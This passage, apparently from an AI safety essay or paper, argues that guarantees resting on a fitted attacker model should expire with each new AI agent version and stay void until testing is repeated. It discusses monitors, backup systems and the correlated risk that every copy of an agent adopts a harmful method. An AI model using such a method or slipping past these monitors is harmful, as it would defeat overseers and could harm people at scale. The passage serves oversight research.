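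**Every attacker model should have an expiry date.** Clymer and colleagues keep evaluating after release, and Ammann wants monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model of the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example includes a backup system that takes over when the model's assumptions fail. A warden can refit a poaching model each season. For an AI agent, we can reasonably infer that a guarantee based on a fitted model should lapse with each new version until testers have repeated the work.

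Because a new version of an AI agent may be widely copied, its safety specification also needs a separate limit on the chance of a very large loss. Suppose each of 1,000 independent poachers has a 1 per cent chance of trying a harmful new method. About ten will try it, and it is very unlikely that a hundred will. Now suppose there are 1,000 copies of one AI agent and a 1 per cent chance that the new version uses the method whenever it can. The expected number is again ten, but the likely outcomes are that none use it or all 1,000 do. The average harm is the same in both cases, so a limit on it would not distinguish them. Kim and colleagues want reviewers' payoffs to reflect rare disasters instead of average error for the same reason.
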